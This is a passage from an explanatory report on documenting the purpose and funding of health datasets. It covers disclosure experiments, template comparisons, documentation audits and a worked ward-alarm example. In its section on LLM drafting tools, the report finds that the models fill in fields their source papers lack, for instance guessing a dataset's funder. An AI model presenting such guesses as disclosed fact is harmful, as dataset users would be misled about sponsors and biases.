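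An editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which published the study, criticised the physicians' tendency to discount industry trials, while NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defended it. Both have a point. It is reasonable to have less confidence in the results if sponsors may have hidden something, but it is harder to justify rating the methods as less rigorous, because the summary described them and they were no worse than in the other versions. Someone who judged datasets this way might reject a well-documented one from a company in favour of a poorly documented one from a university.

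Other experiments found little or no reaction. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug, and 395 completed the survey. They rated the summary's credibility at an average of 4.64 out of 10 when it disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the same psychiatrists strongly agreed, with an average score of 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results. They apparently didn't apply this belief to the trial they were judging.

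Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used summaries of 75 real industry-funded trials with favourable conclusions. They randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners to read one summary each, with no funding statement, with the funder's name, or with the funder's name and the authors' financial interests. Compared with no statement, naming the funder raised confidence by 0.2 points out of 10, and naming the funder and the authors' interests lowered it by 0.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. The trial was designed to detect only large effects, so it may have missed a modest one.

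The design of the experiments may explain why the American internists reacted and the European doctors didn't. According to the NEJM commentary, the internists knew the study was about funding disclosure. They also read three summaries, so they could compare funders. The French and Dutch doctors saw only one summary each and didn't know what the researchers were testing. Someone who opens a datasheet to find out something else, such as how many patients the dataset covers, is more like the French and Dutch doctors.

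A randomised trial with real decisions at stake gives the same impression. In *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John and colleagues (2019) tested whether telling peer reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest changed their ratings of nearly 1,500 papers submitted to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* over four years. The disclosures had no effect on any rating of quality, although the reviewers considered conflicts important and believed they could correct for them. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that the reviewers lacked clear guidance on what to do with the information. Datasheet users are in a similar position, because they may learn that a company paid for the dataset, but nothing in the template helps them decide what to check as a result.

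### Can disclosure make things worse?

More worryingly, disclosure may change how people behave afterwards. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers with better information suggested a value, but some of them earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and earned less than when the advisers did not disclose it. Advisers may feel freer to mislead people they have warned, or they may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect.

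In another experiment, people chose between two rolls of a die for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers could win a prize of their own only if the chooser took the worse roll. Of the choosers advised to take the worse roll, 52% did so when the adviser hid the conflict and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made choosers trust the advice less but feel more pressure to take it, partly because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt.

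This pressure is unlikely to affect people choosing a dataset. It weakened when the choosers decided in private, and someone who decides not to download a dataset doesn't have to face its creators. The coin-jar result is more relevant, because a team that has named its sponsor might feel it has done its duty and worry less about whether the sponsor's preferences shaped the data.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made dishonesty too easy to spot. In one of them, advisers knew the true value lay within a narrow range, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie, and the people they advised often found out. In another, people could punish bad advisers, and the punishment always worked. Cain helped run the experiments on the other side of the dispute,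 so he is defending his own results. But the argument fits datasets well. A team that recruits patients from the clinics its sponsor already works with isn't lying, and may sincerely believe those clinics are typical. Its users will seldom get feedback that would show otherwise.

A funding statement may help most when users can compare the dataset with others. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of conflicted advice more or less at face value, whether or not the adviser disclosed the conflict, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. They did so only when they saw both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could tell that the conflicted advice was biased. A developer choosing among several chest X-ray collections might come close to these conditions, but one studying a rare disease with only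 a single, company-funded dataset would have nothing to compare it with.

Loewenstein and colleagues also cite earlier research on public disclosure, such as health and safety warnings. When disclosure helped, it was usually because the organisations that had to disclose changed their behaviour, less often because readers made better decisions. A university that will have to name the sponsor of a health dataset might refuse to let the sponsor choose the clinics, or insist on the right to release the data whatever they show.

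## Do dataset creators answer these questions, and does answering change what they do?

Few dataset creators seem to fill in a datasheet, though most who release medical data mention a purpose somewhere. Having to state a purpose can change a dataset if the team writes the statement while it can still change its plans. Having to name a sponsor might have a similar effect.

### A purpose written before collection

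Suppose a hospital team wants data on delirium, a sudden confusion common in older people after surgery. Over the coming year, 400 people over 65 will have a hip operation at the hospital. The team plans to ask each of them for consent and to take the delirium diagnoses from the hospital's codes. Then, in the Motivation section, it writes that the dataset should help nurses notice delirium in the three days after a hip operation, including in patients who already have dementia.

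The plan doesn't fit this purpose. Many patients with dementia can't give consent, so the inclusion criteria (the rules on who can take part) would leave them out. The team asks the ethics committee whether a relative may agree on a patient's behalf. The labels also have to change, because some patients with delirium are quiet and drowsy, and staff may never enter a code for them. Nurses will therefore test every patient twice a day. The team also adds a memory test before the operation and records the time of every measurement, because a model that warns nurses can only use information available at the time of the warning.

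Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose 100 of the 400 patients have dementia and half of those develop delirium, compared with 15% of the others. Suppose also that the codes record 40% of cases. The first plan would give

$$300 \times 0.15 \times 0.4 = 18$$

labelled cases, and the revised plan would give

$$100 \times 0.5 + 300 \times 0.15 = 95,$$

if the nurses' tests miss nobody. The revised plan also needs 2,400 tests. If the hospital can't spare the nurses, the team can narrow the purpose before it has recruited anyone.

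The consent form is the hardest part to fix later. A team needs patients' permission to share their data with outsiders who want to train models on it, and some patients will have died or moved away if the team has to ask again. Schuetz and colleagues had to exclude thousands of people from their wearable dataset for lack of this permission.

### A purpose written afterwards

If the team had filled in the Motivation section at the end, as it first planned, it would have had 18 cases and no way to get the rest. It could have written that the dataset supports research on delirium after surgery, which is true of almost any data on the subject. It could also have written that the dataset is for studying delirium in patients without dementia. That description would be accurate and useful, but the team never set out to study those patients specifically.

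A reader can't tell a purpose statement written after the work was done from one that guided it. Dating the statement would help. Creators could quote the purpose from their grant application or ethics protocol, which they had to write before recruiting anyone, and then say what changed.

A team that works with existing hospital records can't change what the nurses measured, but it still chooses which patients and years to extract and how to define the label, so it is worth writing down the purpose before the extraction. Each later version is another chance to ask what the data are for. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the motive for each round of sampling shows in the properties of the resulting data, such as how many records there are and where they come from. One of their interviewees said that many creators don't plan a series of versions, but release a dataset and later find they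 have more data to release.

### Is there evidence that answering changes a dataset?

The delirium team shows how answering could work, but the real evidence is much weaker. Rostamzadeh and colleagues write that people who have produced datasheets found them very useful. Their example is BookCorpus, a collection of books that companies have used to train language models. Researchers who wrote a datasheet for it found several thousand duplicated books and a heavy skew towards some genres. This is a good argument for examining a dataset closely, but those researchers had not created BookCorpus, and they found the duplicates by looking at its contents rather than by explaining why it was made.

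Heinke and colleagues helped write a Healthsheet for their own project's data, the NIH-funded diabetes dataset AI-READI. They report how much work this took, but not whether it led the team to change anything.

To test convincingly whether answering the questions changes what dataset creators do, researchers would randomly assign half of a group of teams still planning their datasets to write the Motivation section first, then compare the two groups' inclusion criteria, labels and consent forms. Research on dataset documentation has mostly used easier methods, such as counting documents and asking people what they think of the templates. These methods can show whether creators answer the questions, but not whether answering changes their decisions.

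### Five templates compared

Heinke and colleagues made the most detailed study of this kind for health data. They compared the datasheet and Healthsheet with three other templates. The Dataset Nutrition Label was inspired by food labels. Accountability Documentation is their name for a set of three documents modelled on how engineers document software. The Data Card is a modular summary from Google Research.

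The templates contain similar questions in different words, so the researchers first broke every question down into simple items such as "details about the funding of the dataset". Six people did this, one for each template and one for the STANDING Together recommendations, and then settled their disagreements as a group. They also used a language model to find pairs of items with similar meanings and merged the duplicates by hand.

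This left 138 distinct items, of which 76 (55%) appear in only one template. STANDING Together's documentation recommendations came to 51 items. Healthsheet covers 29 of these, more than any other template, and the Data Card covers 16. Thirteen, about a quarter, appear in none of the five templates, including competing interests among the creators, so a team that filled in all five would still miss them.

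A count like this misses some differences. The Nutrition Label asks separately who funds the collection of the data and who funds their management, but Heinke and colleagues merged the two questions into a single funding item. Users of the Demographic and Health Surveys would have learned from the answer to the second question who paid to keep the website running. The Nutrition Label is therefore better on funding than the datasheet or Healthsheet, though the count treats all three alike.

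### How many datasets have one?

Heinke and colleagues looked for completed documents in the papers that introduced each template and the articles that cited them. They also searched for typical questions on GitHub, a site where people share code and data. They found 260 documents for 254 datasets. The counts for the individual templates, shown below, add up to slightly less.

| Template | Distinct items | Items in no other template | Documents found | Documents for health data |
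|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 47 | 1 | 176 | 11 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 43 | 14 | 24 | 4 |
| Accountability Documentation | 49 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthsheet | 67 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Data Card | 53 | 28 | 55 | 1 |

Only 18 of the documents describe health data. People cite the templates far more often than they use them. Of 1,332 articles that cited the datasheets paper and that the researchers could search, 64 contained or mentioned an actual datasheet, which is less than 5%. (Many of the others had no dataset to document, so this isn't a rate of refusal.)

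The searches date from March to September 2024 and would have missed documents that companies and hospitals keep private. The numbers have certainly grown since then; ASD-FEAT and EarlyDx, both from 2026, have datasheets. But even several times as many would be few compared with the number of health datasets researchers release.

### What creators and users told the researchers

The study also included a survey, which 29 people completed between July and September 2024. Five of them created health datasets, 14 used them to develop AI models and 10 did both. Of the 29, 27 had heard of the datasheet and 17 had prepared or used one. The researchers recruited at conferences, on social media and among people they knew, so the group was probably more interested in documentation than most.

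Each participant reviewed a randomly assigned template and could then choose to review more. Creators gave 24 ratings of how easy a template would be to complete, of which ten were neutral and six were "difficult". The datasheet was rated easiest, with three of its five ratings "easy" or "very easy". Users gave 45 ratings of usefulness, and 37 (82%) were "useful" or "very useful". All the ratings of Healthsheet were "useful" or "very useful", as were at least half the ratings of each section of the datasheet, including Motivation.

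Those figures are encouraging for users, but the participants rated blank forms. They had to imagine the answers, and presumably imagined good ones. The completed Healthsheet for MIMIC-III, with its vague answers, might have scored lower. The survey also can't show which template is best, because each received only 7 to 11 usefulness ratings and Heinke and colleagues did not test the differences statistically.

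Participants also thought some things were missing from Healthsheet, including ethical approval, the history of the data and clear guidance on appropriate and inappropriate uses. Healthsheet does ask about discouraged uses, in two places. Participants may have wanted something more specific, or they may have overlooked two questions among 83, which would suggest that the form may be too long.

### How often creators state a purpose and a funder

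A creator can explain a dataset's purpose without using a template, so counting datasheets understates how much users can find out. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories. Most of the datasets are unrelated to health. The percentages are the share of pages that contained each piece of information.

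| Information | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 64% | 52% | 68% | 44% | 57% |
| Creators | 88% | 96% | 100% | 60% | 86% |
| Funder | 16% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Recommended uses | 56% | 72% | 64% | 56% | 62% |
| Uses to avoid | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The audit first appeared in 2023, and the repositories, especially Hugging Face, have grown a lot since then. Rondina and colleagues noticed that a dataset's page usually included whatever the repository's form had a field for. For example, every page on OpenML and UCI described the licence, but only about half of those on Hugging Face did. Adding a field for the funder might therefore lead more creators to disclose their funding than advising them to do so.

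Creators of medical datasets answer these questions much more often. In *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets*, Galanty, Luitse and colleagues (2024) examined 37 public datasets of MRI scans, photographs of the retina and heart recordings, all released between January 2019 and June 2023. They found a stated motivation for 95% and funding information for 76%. Among datasets with several versions, 64% included the main reason for the update.

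Part of the gap between 6% and 76% probably comes from where the researchers looked. Galanty and colleagues also read scientific articles about the datasets, and journals commonly require a funding statement. Rondina and colleagues read only the download page. Someone who goes straight to the data may therefore miss a funder that the creators named elsewhere. The medical datasets also came from two platforms used for research competitions, so they may be better documented than most.

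Both audits checked whether information was present, not whether it was any good, so even the purpose given for MIMIC-III would count. Creators tend to state what makes a dataset attractive and are much less ready to describe its weaknesses. Of the 37 medical datasets, 35 had a stated motivation, but only 7 had a description of their limitations and 5 had adequate information about missing data. The general datasets follow the same pattern, with recommended uses on 62 pages and uses to avoid on 2.

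Siddik and Pandit, in *Datasheets for Healthcare AI*, designed a health datasheet with 55 fields, including one for who should benefit from the data. They wanted to test it on a real dataset from Kaggle or Hugging Face, but they found none with enough information on its page, and searching all the related publications would have taken too long, so they used imaginary datasets instead.

### Why creators leave questions unanswered

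All 21 experts whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed said they would use Healthsheets if datasets came with them. But someone else has to write them, and the AI-READI Healthsheet involved more than 15 people and took over two months. One interviewee thought it fair to ask someone who had worked hard on a dataset for a datasheet, but said it shouldn't be the most time-consuming part of the project.

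Good documentation does save creators some time. An interviewee who received about ten emails a day about where to find things in their data expected a central document to help. At five minutes each, those emails would take about 23 working days a year. If a Healthsheet cost 15 people two days each and put an end to the emails, it would pay for itself in about 16 months. For a dataset that attracts one email a week, it would take more than 50 years. (The five minutes and the two days are guesses.)

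This may help explain a pattern in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), which analyzed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had a description with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Popularity may give creators a reason to write more, but people may also prefer well-described datasets.

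Most of the benefit goes to people the creators don't know, and creators get little credit for it. "We don't have good incentives in place right now", one interviewee said. Another said that universities value publications more than shared data, and suggested counting shared datasets in promotion decisions. Heinke and colleagues also blame the lack of rewards, along with unenforced guidelines and a research culture that prizes quick publication. They base this judgment partly on their own experience, and they didn't ask survey participants why they had or hadn't written a datasheet.

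Credit wouldn't solve every problem, because some creators have something to hide. An interviewee imagined having made a dataset that was "very weird or very particular" and wanting to hide that. They thought the creator would write a datasheet to persuade people to use the data, and that standardised reporting or regulation might eventually be needed. Such a creator can safely state a purpose, since they can make it sound as flattering as they like. Listing discouraged uses may put users off, and naming a funder may raise awkward questions. The audits are consistent with this, although haste can also cause omissions.

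The same interviewee was more forgiving of flaws than the imagined creator, saying it was all right for a dataset not to represent everyone as long as users knew that from the start. Creators might be more open if reviewers and funders agreed. The delirium team, for instance, could then admit that it left out patients with dementia without fearing that a reviewer would reject the whole dataset for it.

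### Can software write the answers?

If writing is what keeps creators from completing datasheets, a language model could do it. Gebru and colleagues objected that creators would then stop reflecting, but people have built such tools anyway, mainly because datasets now appear much faster than anyone can document them by hand.

*Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) describes an early tool that searches a paper for relevant passages and has a model answer a chain of questions from those passages alone. The questions cover purposes, gaps and funding, among other things. On 12 scientific papers, averaged over every kind of question, the tool was right 81% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 69% with Flan-UL2, an open model. However, GPT-3.5 was more likely to make things up.

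Both the models and the tests are much better now. For *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) collected 602 papers about datasets and had people check the correct entries for 102 of them. The entries follow Croissant, a standard format that lets software read a dataset's description. The best of the 24 systems they compared gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the whole paper and asked for all 30 fields at once. It scored 0.709 on a scale from 0 to 1. Systems that split the work into several steps did worse and usually cost more.

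On intended uses, the field closest to purpose, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.98 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.99. These scores are impressive, even though the language model that marked the answers tended to be lenient. Intended uses were also the easiest case, since all 102 papers described them. None of the 30 fields covers the funder, the gap the dataset was meant to fill or the reason for making it, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well models extract those.

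The systems did worse when a paper didn't contain the information for a field, because they tended to fill it in anyway. This would be a serious fault for a funding question. A model exposed to text about Floodlight might well generate the reasonable guess that Roche paid for it, and readers would be unable to tell that guess from a disclosure.

Arda and colleagues recommend using such a system to write drafts, which the dataset's creators would then correct. They also want creators to explicitly approve the fields on which human annotators often disagreed. One of their own experiments suggests a problem with this approach. The entries they treated as correct had been checked by people who started from a draft by Claude Sonnet 4.5. To see whether this mattered, the researchers had people check the entries for 10 papers again, this time starting from a draft by GPT-5.4, and then scored both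 models against both sets of checked entries.

| Model | Score when people had checked Sonnet 4.5's draft | Score when people had checked GPT-5.4's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |

Each model did far better when compared with entries that had begun as its own draft. Some of this difference is harmless, because a field can have several acceptable answers and a checker has no reason to replace one with another. But it also suggests that people who review a draft mostly keep it. A busy creator who receives a fluent statement of purpose will probably approve it without doing the thinking that Gebru and colleagues wanted.

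Their objection doesn't apply equally to every question, though. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads the data files and works out facts such as column names and types. It runs on the hospital's own computer, so confidential records don't have to leave the building, and it processed the full MIMIC-IV database in 13 seconds. In several tests, its results matched existing descriptions 97% to 100% of the time. Nobody learns much from typing out column names, so automating that loses little. The tool leaves the descriptive fields to a person, or to an AI system whose answers a person reviews, because the files don't contain the reason the dataset was made.

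Dataset creators could also use a language model to generate questions rather than answers. If the delirium team wrote that its data were for all hip patients, the model could compare this with the participant table and generate a question about why nobody had dementia, which the team would still have to answer itself. That would bring back the question Gebru and colleagues dropped after 2018, about whether the finished dataset achieved its purpose.

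### Why only the creators can confirm a motive

Even a perfect tool can only extract reasons that somebody wrote down. Suppose the delirium data contain no patients with dementia, and the paper doesn't explain why. The team may have wanted to study only people without dementia ($M_1$), or it may have wanted everyone and failed to get consent ($M_2$). If $D$ stands for the dataset and everything published about it, then

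$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_2)}.$$

Both motives would have produced the same rows and the same paper, so the last ratio is 1. The evidence therefore doesn't help a reader tell which motive the team had, and using a more powerful model wouldn't change that. The motive matters to someone who wants to use the data for all hip patients, because if the team tried to include people with dementia, it may know how many it lost and how ill they were.

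Outsiders also get motives wrong even when they have evidence, as Rostamzadeh and colleagues did with the disability scale for multiple sclerosis. Creators may misremember their reasons as tidier than they were, and the doctor, the engineer and the company on a project may each have wanted something different from it. But creators know things that nobody else does, and they often have documents from the time. The delirium team could quote the sentence in its ethics application about asking relatives for consent, and give the date.

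## How does a dataset user decide with the stated purpose in hand?

A dataset user has to compare the dataset's stated purpose with the intended use of the tool they want to build, then work out how each difference would affect the tool. The decision is rarely a plain yes or no, because a dataset can be useless for testing a model, for example, and still be good for part of its training.

### The comparison in items 2.2b and 2.3b

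Two STANDING Together recommendations deal with this comparison. Under item 2.2b, users should make sure their data properly represent the patients the tool is for, and report any under-represented groups. Under item 2.3b, they should report the purpose of each dataset, how it differs from the tool's intended use, and what the differences imply for "the suitability of the dataset for its role". The role matters because the same dataset may suit one, such as early training, but not another, such as the final test.

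The dataset's creators wrote its stated purpose, perhaps years ago, and the tool's developers have to write their own statement of what the tool is for, so that the two can be compared. It makes sense for the developers to do this before they look at datasets, so that they aren't tempted to adjust their statement to fit a convenient one. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022) reports that data scientists said they generally start with a business or research question and judge a dataset in that context. The redesigned label therefore lets readers choose a use case and see information relevant to it.

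Neither item comes with a procedure. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, suggest how a health system could apply the recommendations to a model that detects deterioration in pregnant women, but they acknowledge a lack of tools and operating guidance. (Laws also helped write the recommendations.)

### Six comparisons and four decisions

One workable method is to split the intended use into six parts: permitted use, patients, setting, measurements, label and period. For each part, the user writes down what the dataset offers and what the tool needs, then makes one of four decisions:

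- **Accept** if the difference doesn't matter for this tool and the user can say why.
- **Test** if it might matter and data from the place where the tool will run can settle the question.
- **Repair** if it does matter and the user can correct for it.
- **Reject** if it matters and the user can't correct for it, or if the use is forbidden.

Suppose a hospital wants a model that warns nurses when an adult on a general ward is likely to deteriorate within 24 hours. It finds a large database of intensive-care records from another hospital. According to the datasheet, the creators made it to study the treatment of critically ill adults. (The hospitals and all the figures are invented.)

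| | Intensive-care database | Ward model | Decision | Where the user learns about the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Research only | Patient care | Repair by getting permission | Distribution |
| Patients | Critically ill adults; 20% deteriorate within a day | Ward adults; 2% deteriorate within a day | Repair, then test | Motivation for the type of patient, Composition for the percentage |
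| Setting | One nurse for every two patients | One nurse for every eight | Test | Motivation for the type of unit |
| Measurements | Pulse and blood pressure every minute | Every six hours | Repair, then test | Composition |
| Label | Start of life support, or death | Emergency transfer to intensive care, or death | Reject for testing | Composition and Preprocessing |
| Period | 2012 to 2019 | Now | Test | Collection process |

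The hospital should check the permitted use first, because it can skip the rest of the work if its use isn't allowed. It can probably develop the model under a research licence, but it needs permission to use the model in patient care. The documentation should name the data custodian, the organisation responsible for the dataset, so the hospital knows whom to ask. Access can also come with conditions. Users of the real MIMIC-IV database must complete a training course and sign an agreement, as Chicco, Fabris and Jurman (2025) explain in *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness*.

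One expert whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed wanted to move such rules from written documents into computer systems that enforce them, so that teams would have less to think about. That could work for permitted use, but it wouldn't help much with the other five comparisons, because they depend on what the hospital wants to do.

The lack of children in the database is easy to accept, because the hospital's adult wards don't have any either. The absence of very frail patients is more serious. Some of them have decided against intensive care, so they stay on the ward when they get worse and never enter the database. Under item 2.2b, the hospital should report that they are missing. It can't make up for them by adjusting the existing records, so it needs data from its own wards.

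The hospital can partly repair the measurements by dropping readings that its wards never take, such as those from a tube in an artery, and keeping only one of the minute-by-minute readings every six hours. But ward nurses also take extra readings when a patient worries them. The timing of those extra readings carries information, as it does with the blood tests at 4 am, and the thinned-out data lacks that information.

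The label is the hardest problem. A patient who is already in intensive care can't have an emergency transfer to it, so the database doesn't contain the event that the hospital wants to predict. The start of life support could serve as a substitute label, but intensive-care doctors have the equipment next to the bed and may use it sooner than ward doctors would call for help. The hospital therefore rejects the database for testing. It can still train the model on the database first, so that the model learns how pulse and blood pressure change before a patient gets worse, and then continue training with labels from its own wards.

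The user needs to check whether data from that period still apply, because treatments and equipment may have changed since 2019. Another expert interviewed by Rostamzadeh and colleagues said their life would have been a lot easier if people had documented health data in this much detail 30 years ago.

### How many alarms would be right?

Deterioration is rarer on the ward, so, as with autism screening in the general population, a larger share of the alarms will probably be false. The hospital can calculate the effect before it trains anything. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80%, so it gives an alarm for 80% of the patients who deteriorate. Its specificity is 90%, so it stays silent for 90% of those who don't. In intensive care, the chance that an alarm is right is

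$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.20}{0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.80} \approx 67\%.$$

On the ward it is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 14\%.$$

The counts show where the difference comes from.

| Per 1,000 patients | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Missed patients | 40 | 4 |

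The ward nurses would get about six false alarms for every correct one, and each nurse has four times as many patients as a colleague in intensive care. They might well start to ignore the alarms. For 67% of alarms on the ward to be correct at the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

The hospital can partly repair this by adjusting the model's risk estimates. If patients who deteriorate have similar measurements in both places, and so do patients who don't, the correction is

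$$\text{odds on the ward} = \text{odds in intensive care} \times \frac{0.02/0.98}{0.20/0.80},$$

which multiplies the odds by about 0.08. A patient whose estimated risk was 50% would then have a risk of about 7.5%. The new estimate is more realistic, but the model is no better at telling patients apart. The hospital can reduce the false alarms by raising the risk at which the alarm goes off, but the model will then miss more of the patients who deteriorate.

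Sensitivity and specificity may also change on the ward. Early deterioration might be harder to spot there, while the other patients are healthier and set off fewer false alarms. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, the model would give 12 correct alarms and 49 false ones per 1,000 patients. About 20% of its alarms would be right, up from 14%, but it would miss 8 deteriorating patients instead of 4. The hospital could not tell from any datasheet for the intensive-care records which of these results to expect.

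### Testing on the hospital's own wards

The hospital can start with past ward records that it hasn't used for training. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.1^2} \approx 62$$

patients who deteriorated. At 2%, that means about 3,100 ward patients. If the hospital wants an equally precise figure for women and for men, it needs 62 in each group.

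It should then run the model on current patients without showing anyone the alarms, while staff provide care as usual. If nurses saw an alarm and treated the patient in time, the patient might not deteriorate, and a correct alarm would count as a false one.

With these results, the hospital could write a short statement to meet item 2.3b:

> The database's creators wanted to study the treatment of critically ill adults. This model is for adults on general wards, where about 2% of patients deteriorate within a day, compared with 20% in the database. The database lacks patients who have declined intensive care, and its label differs from ours. The hospital used the database only for the first stage of training, and tested the model on separate records from its own wards.

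The statement should also include the test results. Under item 2.4a, users who find uncertainty or uneven performance across groups should report the clinical risks and how they will monitor and reduce them. For this model, the hospital could count missed patients every month and check whether unusually many are frail.

### What if the purpose is just "research"?

In this example, the Motivation section alone showed that the database covered a different type of patient in a different type of unit. A developer could have learned that within a minute, before applying for access. The other differences were in later sections, but knowing the purpose gave the developer a reason to look for them.

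If the creators had written only "research", as many do, a user would have learned of none of the six differences from the Motivation section. That answer may be honest, but developing a ward model is also research, so a user comparing the two statements would find nothing to report under item 2.3b.

A vague purpose is least helpful when some patients are missing. Alderman and colleagues distinguish between groups that a dataset's purpose excludes, such as adults in a collection of children's chest X-rays, and groups that are missing for structural reasons, such as people who have difficulty moving around and may be less able to attend a trial's screening appointment. The user can look for a companion dataset to cover a group the purpose excludes, but if the reason is structural, similar datasets may well have the same gap. A user who knows only that the purpose was "research" may be unable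 to tell which case applies.

Chicco and colleagues' Venus score rates biomedical datasets on ten questions, each worth up to one point. The first is whether the documentation defines the dataset's origin, context and purpose. Others include whether the dataset has a peer-reviewed publication and unrestricted access. The score is a reasonable way to find well-documented data, but it doesn't show whether a dataset suits a particular use. An intensive-care database could score 10 out of 10 and still have the wrong label for a ward model.

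The user can instead rely on the description of where the data came from and how the creators selected them, and can ask the custodian specific questions. "Why are there no patients over 90?" is more likely to get a useful reply than "What was the purpose?" If nobody answers, the user should report that the documentation has a gap and treat the answer as unknown. For a ward model, the user should then test the model locally or choose other data.

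### Would a mismatch rule out nearly all clinical data?

If dataset users rejected a dataset over any mismatch between its stated purpose and their own, they would rule out nearly all machine learning with hospital records, as van der Lei's "first law" would. Developers would have to discard useful information, because a patient's blood pressure can help predict deterioration whatever the reason it was measured.

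Item 2.3b allows people to use a dataset for something other than its original purpose. Alderman and colleagues say that a dataset can have several other valid uses, and that users should explain why their choice is appropriate. Their example is a clinical trial whose entry rules make its participants unlike the wider population. A developer can still use the trial data, but should report the difference and consider how it might affect the model. If the trial excluded people with kidney disease, the developer could test the model on such patients or tell doctors not to use it for them.

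A better objection is that users may start to write the same harmless sentence about every dataset. "The data were collected for clinical care and may not generalise" would be true of thousands of models. A statement is useful if it names a specific difference and gives the result of a test the model could have failed. The ward figures do this, since a hospital that found 98 false alarms for every 16 correct ones might reasonably abandon the model.

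A matching purpose doesn't guarantee that a dataset is suitable either. Another hospital might have built a dataset specifically for ward warnings but have different rules for when to transfer patients to intensive care. The dataset's label would then have the right name but reflect that hospital's rules. The user should still make the same comparisons, though there will probably be fewer differences to fix.

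### Do datasheets help users notice problems?

All this assumes that users read the documentation and act on it. The most direct test of that assumption is an experiment in Boyd's 2020 doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. The experiment, which also appeared as a journal article in 2021, used photographs of faces, not health data.

Boyd asked 23 people who worked with or studied machine learning to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned a project for a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Everyone received a description of the task and 171 photographs, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well. The questions in an interview afterwards became gradually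 more direct, ending with one about ethical or legal issues.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without prompting | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet read at least some of it, and the one who didn't was the only participant who never mentioned an issue. The result is encouraging but weak. Even if the datasheet had made no difference, randomly assigning these people to groups would have put at least 7 of the 11 who raised an issue unprompted in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. The experiment took place in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so race and policing may have been on participants' minds. Boyd adds that both groups may have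 noticed issues equally often, and the datasheet may only have led people to think such issues were worth mentioning.

The experiment provides little evidence about the Motivation section. Four people raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, but they were reading the parts about confidentiality or how the creators had selected the images. Participants widely agreed that the photographs differed from what the shops' cameras would record, which is the same kind of mismatch as in the ward example. "I want the data from the store", one said. But Boyd's main comparison counts ethical issues, so it doesn't show whether the datasheet helped people notice this mismatch.

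Users who notice a problem may still not know what to do about it. Four participants, all with a datasheet, considered looking for a different dataset. However, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that people in both groups struggled to come up with concrete plans. A 25-minute session may have been too short for that. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 22 studies with evidence on how people produce and use AI documentation, and found limited evidence directly linking documentation to better outcomes. They also cite research in which AI practitioners looked at the documentation only briefly before arranging a meeting or discussion.

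Documentation could give users false confidence. One of Boyd's participants took the existence of a datasheet as a sign that people had already discussed some of the concerns, but still read it critically. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83 people saw explanations of a discriminatory model's predictions with different amounts of extra information. The extra information led to support that the model didn't deserve. This result about explanations may not apply to datasheets, but a long datasheet with a vague purpose could plausibly have a similar effect.

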